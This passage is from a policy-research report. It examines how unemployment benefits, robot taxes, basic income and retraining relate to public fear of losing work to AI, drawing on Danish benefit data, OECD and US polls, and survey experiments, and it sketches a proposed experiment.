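*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that an earlier Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI on earnings or hours. The two studies are compatible because the gap in the central bank's data widened steadily, so earlier data would have shown a smaller one, and wages had still not moved by late 2025.

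The same paper summarises American data that show a similar pattern. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while older workers in those occupations gained jobs. The two countries have very different benefit systems, but young workers seem to be the most affected in both.

### Where AI strains the model

A system that insures people against dismissal gives less help to people who can't get hired in the first place. A Danish graduate can claim unemployment benefits without having worked, but only for one year. Without children to support, she gets 15,759 kroner a month in 2026, according to *Dagpengesatser pr. 1/1-2026* (2025) from 3F, a large trade union. If she is under 30, this falls after about three months to just under half the normal maximum, or roughly 10,800 kroner. Hiring at firms with AI has suffered most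 among young graduates, who have some of the weakest protection in the system.

Well-paid professionals face a different problem, because the cap makes their benefits small compared with their salaries. a-kasser.dk's *Supplement to unemployment benefits in the first three months* shows that the normal cap applies to anyone who earned more than about 26,600 kroner a month. The 2026 rates work out as follows for long-standing members of a fund:

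| Previous monthly pay (kroner) | Benefit in first three months | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 83% of pay | 83% of pay |
| 35,000 | 75% | 63% |
| 45,000 | 58% | 49% |
| 80,000 | 33% | 28% |

(These are shares of pay before tax. The lowest earner gets 83% and not 90% because the calculation first deducts an 8% labour market contribution.)

Funke found that high earners were especially worried about automation under flat-rate systems. Denmark's system is earnings-related, but for people on high salaries it works almost like a flat-rate one, so it may give a Danish lawyer on 80,000 kroner little reassurance. Some unions sell private top-up insurance, but its price would presumably rise if AI made many lawyers unemployed at once.

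Raising the cap would help, but it would mean spending public money on people who were recently well paid. Professional unions would probably support it more than taxpayers earning 30,000 kroner a month would.

Retraining is also harder when AI affects many occupations at once. If the claims handler takes a short course in bookkeeping, she may end up in another job that AI can do. A hospital job might be safer, but a Danish nursing degree takes three and a half years, longer than her benefits last.

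Denmark is meanwhile reducing some of its support for the unemployed. The reform will cut about 500,000 interviews, and funds and municipalities can exempt up to a quarter of unemployed people from interviews and activation if they think those people can manage alone. Denmark spent 3.5 billion kroner in 2024 on mentoring and one category of guidance and training, and it plans to cut about a third of that, according to Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Endelig aftale med Kommunernes Landsforening om udmøntning af beskæftigelsesreformen*. The reductions may be sensible while most people find work quickly. Among the main concerns about the Danish model, Larsen lists what would happen to these policies if unemployment rose, and mentions the budget cuts.

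In a 2016 review, the OECD found that Danes who lost their jobs in large collective dismissals got faster and better support than those dismissed from small firms. So far AI has mostly reduced hiring at small firms, but if they start dismissing people, those workers may get slower help.

Public-sector jobs may not stay secure either. According to *30.000 årsværk* (Sanganee, 2026), an article in a left-wing newspaper, the Danish government's programme calls for a "massive" investment in AI to free at least 30,000 full-time public-sector posts. The government could move the staff to other work instead of dismissing them. In Clark and Postel-Vinay's study, permanent public employees felt the most secure of all workers, and their sense of security did not depend on unemployment benefits. If AI makes their jobs less secure, the benefits may start to matter to them as well.

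## What people who fear losing work to AI ask governments to do

Nordic unions mostly ask for training and a say in how employers use AI. But across the OECD, workers who expect AI to take their own job tend to be less keen on retraining than people who feel their jobs are safe, and much keener on a robot tax (a tax on replacing workers with machines or software).

The OECD's 2024 Risks that Matter survey covered more than 27,000 people in 27 countries. About 35% thought an AI tool was likely to take over their job within five years. The share was about the same at every level of education, although earlier waves of automation mostly threatened workers with less schooling.

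The survey also asked about four policies for dealing with technological change. These estimates of support hold education, income, type of contract, sex and age constant:

| Policy | People who fear AI will take their job | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Robot taxes | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Retraining | about 53% | more than 60% |
| More generous unemployment benefits | about half | slightly fewer |

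People who fear losing work to AI rank robot taxes first, while people who feel safe prefer retraining. Because most people feel safe, retraining is the most popular policy overall. A government that followed the overall ranking would fund retraining, which appeals most to people who don't expect to need it.

Retraining takes a long time to help and may not work, while someone who expects to be out of a job next year will need an income straight away. People who feared losing work to AI were less keen on retraining at every age and level of education, so the result isn't just due to older workers not wanting to go back to school. In fact, support for retraining rose with age.

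Robot taxes also appeal to some people who dislike benefits. Those who thought that many welfare recipients didn't deserve their money were less likely to support unemployment benefits or a basic income, but more likely to support robot taxes and retraining. This makes sense, because a robot tax is meant to keep people in work. Richer people were less supportive of benefits and a basic income, but support for robot taxes didn't vary with income.

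### Better benefits and the demand for robot taxes

Chaudoin and Mangini's model treats compensation and restriction as substitutes. If they are, workers in generous welfare states who fear losing work to AI should be less supportive of both better benefits and restrictions than similar workers elsewhere.

The 2024 data support only the first half of this prediction. Where public social spending was a larger share of GDP, people who feared AI were less likely to want more generous unemployment benefits or a basic income. The same was true, to a lesser extent, of retraining. But they supported robot taxes about as much as their counterparts in countries that spent little.

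A good safety net seems to satisfy people's demand for financial support without reducing their demand for restrictions on AI. Benefits alone may therefore not be enough for a government to win acceptance of AI. One likely reason is that people want to keep their work as well as their income, and benefits replace only the income.

Another explanation fits the compensation hypothesis better. Robot taxes raise money, and welfare states rely heavily on taxing wages. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026) point out in *Milken-Harris Poll* that the American government would lose part of its tax base if AI shifted income from workers to the owners of capital. People in countries with generous benefits would have more to lose if the same happened there. A worried Dane might therefore support a robot tax to keep the unemployment insurance funds solvent, without wanting to slow AI down. The 2024 data can't separate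 that motive from a wish to restrict AI.

The analysis could also easily have missed a modest effect on support for robot taxes, because it covered only 27 countries and measured generosity by total social spending. The survey didn't interview anyone both before and after they gained or lost a benefit, so the data can't show how a reform would change support for robot taxes in the country that adopted it.

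Generous benefits could also reduce support for robot taxes by making fewer people afraid in the first place, which a comparison among the fearful would miss. That effect would probably be small. Suppose better benefits cut the share of people who fear AI from 50%, roughly the level in Türkiye, to 20%, roughly the level in Austria. If the averages in the table still applied, overall support for robot taxes would be:

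- Before: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 47% = 53.5%
- After: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 47% = 49.6%

This is a fall of only about four points, even though the drop in fear is much larger than any benefit reform is likely to achieve. New jobs may do more to reduce the demand for restriction. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report that people were much less keen on strict regulation of workplace AI when the AI created jobs as well as destroying them.

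### What threatened workers wanted before ChatGPT

Earlier research instead suggested that workers threatened by technology mainly want money. In the 2016 European Social Survey of 21 countries, people whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to want the government to reduce income differences. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in automation risk raised support by 2.4 percentage points, while a similar increase in income lowered it by 9.8 points and a similar move to the political right lowered it by 17.5.

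People in these jobs were no more likely than others to want a basic income. They were less likely to want more training for the unemployed, by about 4 points per standard deviation of automation risk, although this result was not significant with a second measure of that risk. The wording probably explains some of the lower support, since the survey asked whether the government should pay for the training by cutting unemployment benefits, which people in these jobs may expect to need.

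Busemeyer and Tober (2022), in *Dealing with Technological Change*, used a better question. In the 2020 wave of Risks that Matter, 24,676 people in 24 countries imagined that their government had set up a fund to help with technological change, and divided 100 points between five ways of spending it. The average allocation was fairly even:

| Use of the fund | Average points |
|---|---|
| Education and training for young people | 22 |
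| Basic income | 22 |
| Retraining for people of working age | 21 |
| More generous benefits, such as unemployment benefits | 18 |
| Subsidies to the hardest-hit industries | 17 |

Workers who were more afraid of losing their job to technology allocated more to benefits and less to education and retraining. The most afraid allocated about 3 points more to benefits than the least afraid. That is a modest difference given the large gap in fear, but it is in the same direction as the 2016 data.

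Busemeyer and Tober also compared countries by their replacement rates. Among the least fearful workers, those with benefits as low as Türkiye's gave about 4 points more to benefits and 3 points less to retraining than those with benefits as high as Denmark's. This gap closed as fear increased, and the most fearful workers divided the money in much the same way wherever they lived.

### Why the surveys disagree

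The 2020 and 2024 results seem to conflict. In 2024, fearful people in generous countries were less likely than fearful people elsewhere to ask for better benefits, but in 2020 both groups allocated the same share of the fund to benefits.

The different questions can explain this. People dividing 100 points must use all of them, so their answers show their priorities, not how much they want in total. A frightened Dane who would be content with a small rise in benefits and a frightened Turk who wants them doubled could both give benefits 25 points. In 2024, people could support or reject each policy separately, and the Dane might well have said Danish benefits were already high enough. The 2016 survey, which also had no points budget, fits the 2024 pattern. In countries with high social spending, workers at risk of automation were less inclined to demand more redistribution or a basic income.

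The two waves also measured generosity differently, one by replacement rates and the other by total social spending. This difference is less likely to be the reason, because Busemeyer and Tober got similar results when they used spending on active labour market policy instead.

The results also differ on what frightened workers want most. In the 2020 budget question they favoured benefits, while in 2024 their fear was more closely linked to support for robot taxes and a basic income than for unemployment benefits. But the 2020 question offered only ways to spend money, so nobody could choose a robot tax, and the difference may not mean that generative AI changed workers' minds.

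The same 2020 survey did ask about robot taxes elsewhere. Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues (2022), in *Preferred policy responses to technological change*, analysed questions that let people support or oppose each policy without a budget. Frightened workers already favoured robot taxes, two years before the release of ChatGPT. They also favoured limits on working hours, better benefits and a basic income. (The item asked about a tax on "robots and/or technology companies", so some people may simply have wanted Google to pay more tax.)

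People who supported one of these policies tended to support the others, so Busemeyer and colleagues could combine robot taxes, shorter hours, better benefits and a basic income into a single index of support for protection. This is further evidence against the idea that people see compensation as a substitute for restriction, since people who did would be less likely to want both. However, a generally left-wing outlook could produce the same pattern even if better benefits would make some people stop wanting a robot tax.

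In one contrary finding, support for the whole index was lower in countries that spent more on active labour market policy. Because the index mixes robot taxes with benefits, the lower support could have come entirely from people who saw no need for better benefits. The finding also covers all workers, not just those who fear losing work. Still, good help with finding a new job might reduce demand for robot taxes, even though total social spending does not. Researchers could check this by testing whether support for robot taxes alone is lower in countries that spend more on active labour market policy.

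The 2020 data also suggest how professionals might react as AI threatens more of their work. Graduates and high earners who felt safe supported protection less than other workers did. Among people very afraid of losing their job to technology, graduates and high earners wanted protection as much as anyone else. But a pessimistic temperament could have influenced both their fears and their policy views.

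### Basic income, jobs or training?

American polls in 2026 found broad support for helping displaced workers, but the options ranked very differently from poll to poll. The survey company Verasight asked 1,000 adults to tick every policy they wanted from a list of seven (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund each of several programmes. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports an international survey by the nonprofits Windfall Trust and Collective Intelligence Project, in which people had to choose between guaranteed jobs and a guaranteed income.

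| Poll | Format | Basic income or similar | Jobs programme or guarantee | Retraining | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose each | 59% | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| Verasight | Tick any that apply | 40% | not offered | 37% | 36% |
| Perrigo | Choose one of two | 39% | 52% | not offered | not offered |

Basic income came last in one poll, while a similar payment came first in another. Neither ranking means much without the question wording. Verasight's version was an "AI dividend" for all Americans, paid for by taxing AI companies and data centres, so respondents were judging both a payment and a tax on unpopular businesses. The poll described retraining as a way to ensure "optimal and safe AI use", which sounds more like training to use chatbots than training for another occupation. The differences between its most popular options were also within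 the margin of error.

The term "AI dividend" has no settled meaning either. The dividend in Verasight's poll would go to everyone, whereas the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* mentions a plan by the congressional candidate Alex Bores for one that would act as insurance for people facing job loss. Two politicians could both cite strong support for an AI dividend and have different policies in mind.

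Support for basic income is higher when polls don't offer an alternative policy. A Rasmussen poll commissioned by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, found that 62% of voters supported taxing technology companies to pay every American a basic income. According to The Western Journal, a conservative outlet that disliked the result, 60% of conservatives were in favour. The poll's result is close to the figure from Data for Progress, a left-wing organisation, so partisan sponsorship probably doesn't explain the high support.

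People seem to prefer guaranteed jobs to guaranteed income when they have to choose. In the survey that Perrigo reports, jobs beat income by 13 points. The survey covered just over 1,000 people from 60 countries, an average of about 17 per country, so it is weak evidence about any one country. But Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a poll of 12,000 Americans with a similar result. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned polling firm, asked them to imagine a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work, and they still preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income. Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred the jobs guarantee, while consistent Democrats were more inclined towards a basic income.

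When voters answered in their own words in Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, mentions of a basic income were concentrated among younger people and Democrats. The broad support for a basic income in other polls probably includes many people who would accept one but would not have thought to ask for it.

In a Milken Institute-Harris poll from May 2026, 80% of Americans also wanted the government to start preparing programmes to help workers change jobs. Kornbluh and Rodney, one of whom works for the polling company, conclude that workers want help through the transition and "not a check to sit it out". They report support for wage insurance, free community college and advance notice of layoffs. In the OECD data, workers who feared losing their job to AI were less keen on retraining than those who didn't. Most people in a general poll don't expect to lose their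 own job to AI, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Who pays and who asks

Small changes to a question can affect support as much as the choice of policy. In Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026), 65% of Americans favoured a federal jobs guarantee funded by a 5% tax increase on incomes over $200,000. Support for the same guarantee was 75% in a parallel group that read about a tax on incomes over $1 million, which fewer people would have to pay. TechRadar reports that 69% of Americans supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, but only 64% did when the question linked the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders.

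CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested how solid public support was for 79 economic policies. CSAIP promotes policies to spread the gains from AI, and Blue Rose Research ran the survey. People read short arguments for and against each policy and then had to choose a side. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. The 12 most popular policies each had at least 70% in favour, a lead of at least 40 points.

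Forced-choice questions may make support look firmer than it is, since people with no opinion still have to pick a side. CSAIP also warns that the most popular policies may not be the most effective. Retraining, for example, could be popular with voters and still fail if AI reduced the number of jobs to retrain for.

Blue Rose Research has drawn criticism for mixing polling with party politics. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank generally favourable to the technology industry, attacks an earlier report by the firm. The last slide of that report discusses which messages about AI increase support for Democrats. That is a good reason to be careful with the firm's choice of questions, but not enough reason to dismiss its data. In the slides, Blue Rose Research (2026) also reports that 44% of Americans were optimistic about the development of AI and 41% pessimistic, which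 is not an alarming result.

The polls are less informative about support for restricting AI. In Verasight's June poll, only 18% of people wanted to ban AI and 9% wanted the government to do nothing, so most were somewhere in between. Taxes on AI companies are popular, but they are not necessarily robot taxes. Brookings points out that some proposals discourage automation, while others redistribute wealth or temporarily replace income. A tax on an AI company's profits might not make it more expensive for an insurance firm to replace its claims staff with AI. If the tax revenue is paid out as a dividend, voters even have a reason to want the company to prosper.

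People may support a tax on replacing workers with AI because they want fewer workers replaced, or because they want someone else to pay for the consequences. Researchers could find out which by asking people to choose between a tax on each job replaced and a tax on AI profits, with both raising the same amount for the same unemployment benefits.

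## Experiments on job losses, gains and compensation

Ordinary surveys can't show whether fear of losing a job to AI makes people want a robot tax, or whether pessimistic people tend to hold both views. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads what. Suppose a computer randomly picks 1,000 out of 2,000 people to read a text about AI and job losses. The two groups will have roughly the same mix of outlooks, politics and occupations, so if their answers differ by more than luck can explain, the text must be the cause. The weakness is that people answer a minute or two after reading a few paragraphs, and reading about a benefit is not much like having paid into an unemployment insurance fund for twenty years.

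### Job losses with something in return

In a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, Sacchi and Buzzelli found that people want looser rules for workplace AI when it also creates jobs. The survey covered four Nordic countries (Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden) as well as Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, South Korea and the United States. Their article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to "between 2024 and 2025" in another. Either way, it came before the arguments of autumn 2026 about slowing down the most advanced AI.

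People wanted the strictest rules when AI eliminated jobs without raising the firm's profit. This suggests that they weigh losses against gains, and count even an employer's profit as a gain of sorts, more than they resent companies that get rich at their workers' expense. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the effect on jobs mattered to people across the political spectrum, including radical-right voters.

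New jobs compensate for lost ones, but unlike social insurance, they may not help the person who lost her job. If income protection has a similar effect, Danes on ordinary pay should be less alarmed by job losses than Americans, who stand to lose more. A survey that covers both countries could show such a difference. On the related question of whether an independent authority should regulate generative AI, support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain, with the Nordic countries in between.

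Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, put numbers on the gains and losses. In March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, they asked 8,033 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States about a manufacturing firm that introduces a new computer-based technology. Some people read only about the costs: up to 150 workers would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower pay. Others read that some jobs would go, new ones would appear and prices could fall, but saw no figures. The largest group saw tables with exact changes in jobs, wages and prices, which varied at random. Everyone then rated how fair the firm's decision was, from 1 to 5:

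| What people read | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| Costs only | 3.23 |
| Costs and benefits, without figures | 3.68 |
| Costs and benefits, with figures | 3.37 |

Thinking a decision is fair is close to accepting it, so these results suggest that people accept automation more readily when they hear about its benefits. Vague descriptions of the benefits impressed them more than exact figures, probably because they imagined something better than the tables showed. In the average table, prices fell by 21%, but 33 of the firm's 400 jobs disappeared and the remaining low-skilled workers took a 25% pay cut. The tone of the texts may also explain some of the gap, since the costs-only text quoted a worker with 20 years at the firm who called the change "devastating".

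Among the figures in the tables, prices mattered most. The average fairness rating was 3.52 when the price of the product halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same. Even going from the worst combination of prices and jobs to the best raised the average only from 3.09 to 3.60. Prices also mattered most when the same lead researcher later compared AI with offshoring.

Magistro and colleagues asked about eight government policies, including more social spending, a basic income and a tax on automation, and none of the texts changed support for any of them much. Retraining was the most popular policy in every group. People's views of a firm's decision therefore seem easier to change than their views of policy. If the same is true of compensation, a promise of better benefits might make automation look fairer without reducing support for a tax on it.

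### A politician's promise

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to testing a promise, although that was not their aim. Their experiment in late 2024 covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most of them read one of three statements by an invented politician, and a control group read none. Each statement contained a forecast and a promise:

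| Statement | Forecast | Promise | Change in share who wanted politicians to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs, worse conditions | Protect workers from automation and AI | +6.7 points |
| Balanced | Uncertain, with gains and losses | Promote the technology and protect workers | +4.0 points |
| Optimistic | Higher productivity, new jobs | Promote automation and AI | −2.6 points |

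In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which combined a gloomy forecast with a promise of protection, raised that share. The promise itself might have reassured people and lowered the share, but the experiment can't isolate its effect because no group read the forecast without the promise. The promise was also vague, since a politician could protect workers with better benefits, stricter dismissal laws or a ban on some uses of AI.

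The results were similar in all three countries, even though Germany and the United States treat unemployed people very differently. This is some evidence that a better safety net does not make people calmer about bad news, but three countries are too few to show much more.

People also chose their favourite from nine policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. Battiston and colleagues count unemployment benefits, minimum wages, a basic income and lower taxes on labour as redistribution. Simply mentioning AI's economic effects seems to make some people think about sharing the gains. Support for taxing robots depended more on which statement people had read, with a clear difference between the pessimistic and optimistic ones.

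The experiment also included real petitions on Change.org. About 43% of people said they intended to sign one, but only around 3% did, which is a good reason not to take stated intentions literally. Of the roughly 340 people who signed, 52% chose a balanced petition, 36% a pessimistic one and 12% an optimistic one. The petitions were based on the politician's statements, so the majority who chose the balanced one backed something like embedded liberalism, in which the technology goes ahead and the government protects workers.

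### Warnings about job losses

Menon and Zhang tested whether people worry more about losing work to AI when the threat seems closer. Their experiment, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises, divided 2,440 American adults into a control group and three groups that read about job losses from "transformative AI". The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The text named threatened occupations ranging from software engineers to nurses.

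Taken together, the warnings made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change support for a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Nearer dates were generally no more alarming than distant ones. When the researchers examined each date separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible. The survey took place in March 2024, when many people probably found a forecast for 2026 hard to believe.

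The result is some evidence against the second link in the compensation hypothesis, that lower insecurity leads to higher acceptance. If making people more worried about jobs does not make them want limits on automation, making them less worried may not reduce their demand for limits either. But the warnings raised concern only modestly, and a benefit worth most of a person's salary might have a larger effect than a forecast they only half believe.

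Other experiments with warnings have mostly found small effects on policy views. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, people read news about how technology affects either routine or white-collar jobs. The researchers expected them to favour regulation, especially when the news concerned their own type of job, but the average response was modest. Zhang's earlier experiments changed what people believed about automation without changing the policies they wanted.

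More vivid demonstrations may work better. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the video affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. Gallego and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment in Spain, where written information about technological risk increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation.

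When experiments of this kind change policy views at all, they seem to change views on restriction more often than views on compensation. That fits the OECD's 2024 data, in which workers who feared losing their jobs to AI favoured robot taxes above other policies. One exception is a British experiment by Jeffrey, cited by Magistro and colleagues, in which politicised rhetoric about automation made people more likely to consider the resulting inequality unfair, which increased their support for redistribution.

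Information can also reassure people. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect jobs. The findings reduced their concerns, although the effect depended on their existing beliefs about the future of work. A government could therefore reduce fear of displacement without spending on benefits, as long as the reassuring findings were true. The first version of the paper was written in July 2022, so the findings concerned earlier kinds of automation.

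### Trying the technology

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had people use AI instead of reading about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks. Participants improved a badly written email, judged two opposing texts about basic income and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to. These were the effects on people's views afterwards:

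| Statement | Agreed in the group without ChatGPT | Difference in the group with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Software, AI or a robot is likely to replace my job within five years | 19.1% | −2.7 points (not significant) |
| I am likely to lose my job for lack of technological skills | 9.2% | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |
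| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |

People who used ChatGPT became more accepting of AI and less supportive of restricting it. Their fear of losing their own jobs hardly changed, so greater job security can't explain the shift. Usefulness is a more likely reason, since the vast majority of them rated ChatGPT useful or very useful.

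Fear of catastrophe fell the most, which is a little alarming. Having a chatbot tidy up an email gives a person almost no evidence about whether a much more capable system could escape human control. People's sense of that danger can evidently change a good deal without good evidence and without any change in the danger itself.

Support for government training also rose among the people who used ChatGPT, by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Their support for the unemployed and for a job guarantee rose by about 0.13 and 0.14, but these increases were only marginally significant. Haslberger and colleagues think that people who expected to benefit became more concerned about others who might not. Lim's finding that people who embrace technology are also more supportive of the welfare state is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, some of the association between acceptance and support for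 benefits exists because people who like the technology want to help those it harms.

Another possible reason is that ChatGPT's answers may have influenced people's views on welfare. Just before the welfare questions, people in the ChatGPT group had used it to help them judge arguments for and against basic income. Using ChatGPT also raised support for government help for the unemployed by about 0.3 points among men and lowered it by about 0.3 points among women. Two-thirds of the sample were men, so a sample with equal numbers of men and women might have shown no average increase.

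Fear of displacement may not stay low either. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* notes that ChatGPT was still new in mid-2023 and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely. Even then, far fewer people in the experiment feared replacement than in any country in the OECD surveys. The experiment's sample was unusual, and Haslberger and colleagues also suspect that the OECD questionnaire inflates concern by prompting people to think about risks before asking about technology.

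### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers have varied what people read about jobs, catastrophe (Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*) and forms of regulation (Lundgren and Tallberg's 2026 *Governing Artificial Intelligence*). No published study seems to have promised a randomly chosen group better unemployment benefits, wage insurance or a basic income and then measured whether they were more willing to accept AI.

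These studies usually treat compensation as something people might ask for. In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022) asked Americans whether the government should support a worker who had lost a job to technology, to a foreign worker or to a domestic worker. The answers show who people think deserves benefits, but not whether the benefits would make them feel better about the technology.

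PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* describes an experiment in which 3,049 Americans and Canadians read about a company adopting generative AI. The experiment varied the probability that the company's workforce would benefit overall. Social insurance doesn't change that probability, but it reduces the financial loss if the outcome is bad. People may respond differently to a smaller loss than to a lower chance of loss, even when both have the same effect on expected income.

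Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, Denmark, India and the United States whether they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income. A majority said they would leave if it matched their current salary, but a fifth would refuse even offers of up to 120% of it. People who valued the work itself were especially likely to refuse.

These attachments to work were spread evenly across income groups and between blue-collar and white-collar workers. So even an unemployment benefit that replaced someone's whole salary would leave many people feeling worse off, and a government could not easily identify them by pay or occupation. But Jacobs asked about leaving a job voluntarily. Someone who would turn down the money to keep working might still be much less worried about AI if she knew the money was available.

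In theory, a credible promise to share the gains could persuade voters to accept a lot of automation. Roy and Saha, in *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace*, model an election in which parties promise how far they will limit automation and how they will distribute the surplus. When automation is productive enough, the result is maximum automation, with the whole surplus going to the working population. Every worker might lose her job, but most can expect to earn more than before. Real voters might reject that bargain because they dislike the risk, enjoy their work or don't believe the politician.

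### How to test it

A better experiment would give everyone the same forecast, which would avoid the problem with the politician's statements. It might describe a plan to let employers use AI freely in office work and say that one in five office workers could lose their jobs within five years. Each participant would then read one of six endings, chosen at random:

- no promise of any kind
- unemployment benefits of 80% of previous pay for two years, without a cap, whatever the reason for the job loss
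- wage insurance that makes up most of the difference if someone's next job pays less
- a basic income for every adult
- a guaranteed public job at a similar wage
- better railways.

The promise of railways is included because people may feel better after any announcement of public spending. The promise of a guaranteed job would help to show whether people want to keep working or only to keep their income. All five promises should cost the same and be funded by the same stated tax, since people likely to gain from AI may object to paying.

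Separate questions about each fear, acceptance and restriction would help to show whether people treated the promise as insurance, as a warning or as a reason to trust the government:

| Outcome | If the benefit works only as insurance | If the promise sounds like a warning | If the promise builds trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of losing own job | No change | Higher | No change |
| Worry about income after a job loss | Lower | Unclear | Lower |
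| Expected chance that AI escapes human control | No change | No change or higher | Lower |
| Willingness to see employers use AI | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Support for a tax on replacing workers | Lower | Higher | Unclear |
| Support for strict rules on the most powerful AI | No change | No change or higher | Higher |

The order of these questions should vary at random, in case asking about jobs first makes people more pessimistic about everything else. Asking the same people again a month later would also help, because a short-lived effect is of little use to a government.

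### Would anyone believe it?

Americans might well doubt the promise of 80% benefits after the end of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Suppose the promise would raise acceptance by 10 points among people who believed it. If 40% believed it, average acceptance would rise by 4 points. If only 10% did, the average would rise by 1 point, and the researchers would probably conclude that compensation doesn't work.

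They should therefore ask people how likely they think they would be to get the money if they lost their jobs three years from now. Comparing believers with doubters would not be enough, because people who trust the government may like AI more anyway. It would be better to vary the credibility of the promise at random. Some people could read that a minister has announced the benefit, and others that parliament has passed the law and put the money in a separate fund. If belief matters, acceptance should be higher in the group that read about the law.

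A real contract would be even more convincing. Researchers could give a random group of office workers private insurance that topped up their benefits if they lost their jobs within two years. If 2,450 people received it, 5% of them lost their jobs and each claim cost €10,000, the payouts would total about €1.2 million. That is expensive for a survey, but a government considering a permanent increase in benefits could easily afford it.

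### How many people and which countries

The figure of 2,450 comes from a standard calculation. Suppose half of people accept AI without a promise, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference at the usual 5% level of significance. The number of people they need in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.04² = 2,450

Six endings would therefore require 14,700 people in one country. Four points is a reasonable target because the balanced statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment changed demand for intervention by that much.

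Showing that a promise works better in one country than in another requires more people. To detect a 4-point difference between its effects in Britain and Denmark, each group in each country would need about 4,900 people. Comparing only the 80% benefit with no promise would then require 19,600 people, still fewer than Sacchi and Buzzelli surveyed. The compensation hypothesis predicts a larger effect in Britain, where most workers would gain more from the new benefit, but other differences between the countries could produce the same result.

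Denmark allows a neater test within one country. A promise to replace 80% of pay would add nothing for a long-standing unemployment fund member who earns 25,000 kroner a month, because their existing benefit is already slightly higher. A lawyer who earns 80,000 kroner would gain a lot, because their existing benefit is capped. If the promise makes the lawyer more willing to accept AI and does not change the lower earner's view, insurance is probably the reason. If it affects both equally, they are probably responding to something else, such as the impression that the government has a plan.

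## Whether fear of job loss and fear of catastrophe are separate

Whether better benefits could calm people who worry about losing control of AI depends on how that fear is connected to the fear of losing work. The two fears could be separate in at least four senses:

- one fear could be more common than the other
- different people could have them
- they could have different causes, so that one can change while the other stays the same
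- they could lead people to want different policies.

Evidence that fear of job loss and fear of catastrophe are equally common would not show that the two are related. Fear of dogs and fear of heights, for instance, might be equally common but unrelated.

If fear of losing their jobs makes people gloomier about AI in general, social insurance that reduces this fear should also reduce their fear of catastrophe a little. If both fears come from something else, such as distrust of AI companies, social insurance will probably leave fear of catastrophe unchanged.

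### What Americans said in September 2026

Four polls from September 2026 asked Americans about the dangers of AI. AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and CBS News asked about human control, human survival or AI acting on its own, while YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers AI risks in general. The wording below comes from the published reports, which may shorten the questions.

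| Poll | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | "protecting U.S. workers" as a government priority | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | "keeping AI under human control" as a government priority | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
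| CBS News | AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most worry about this |
| YouGov | AI risks are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |

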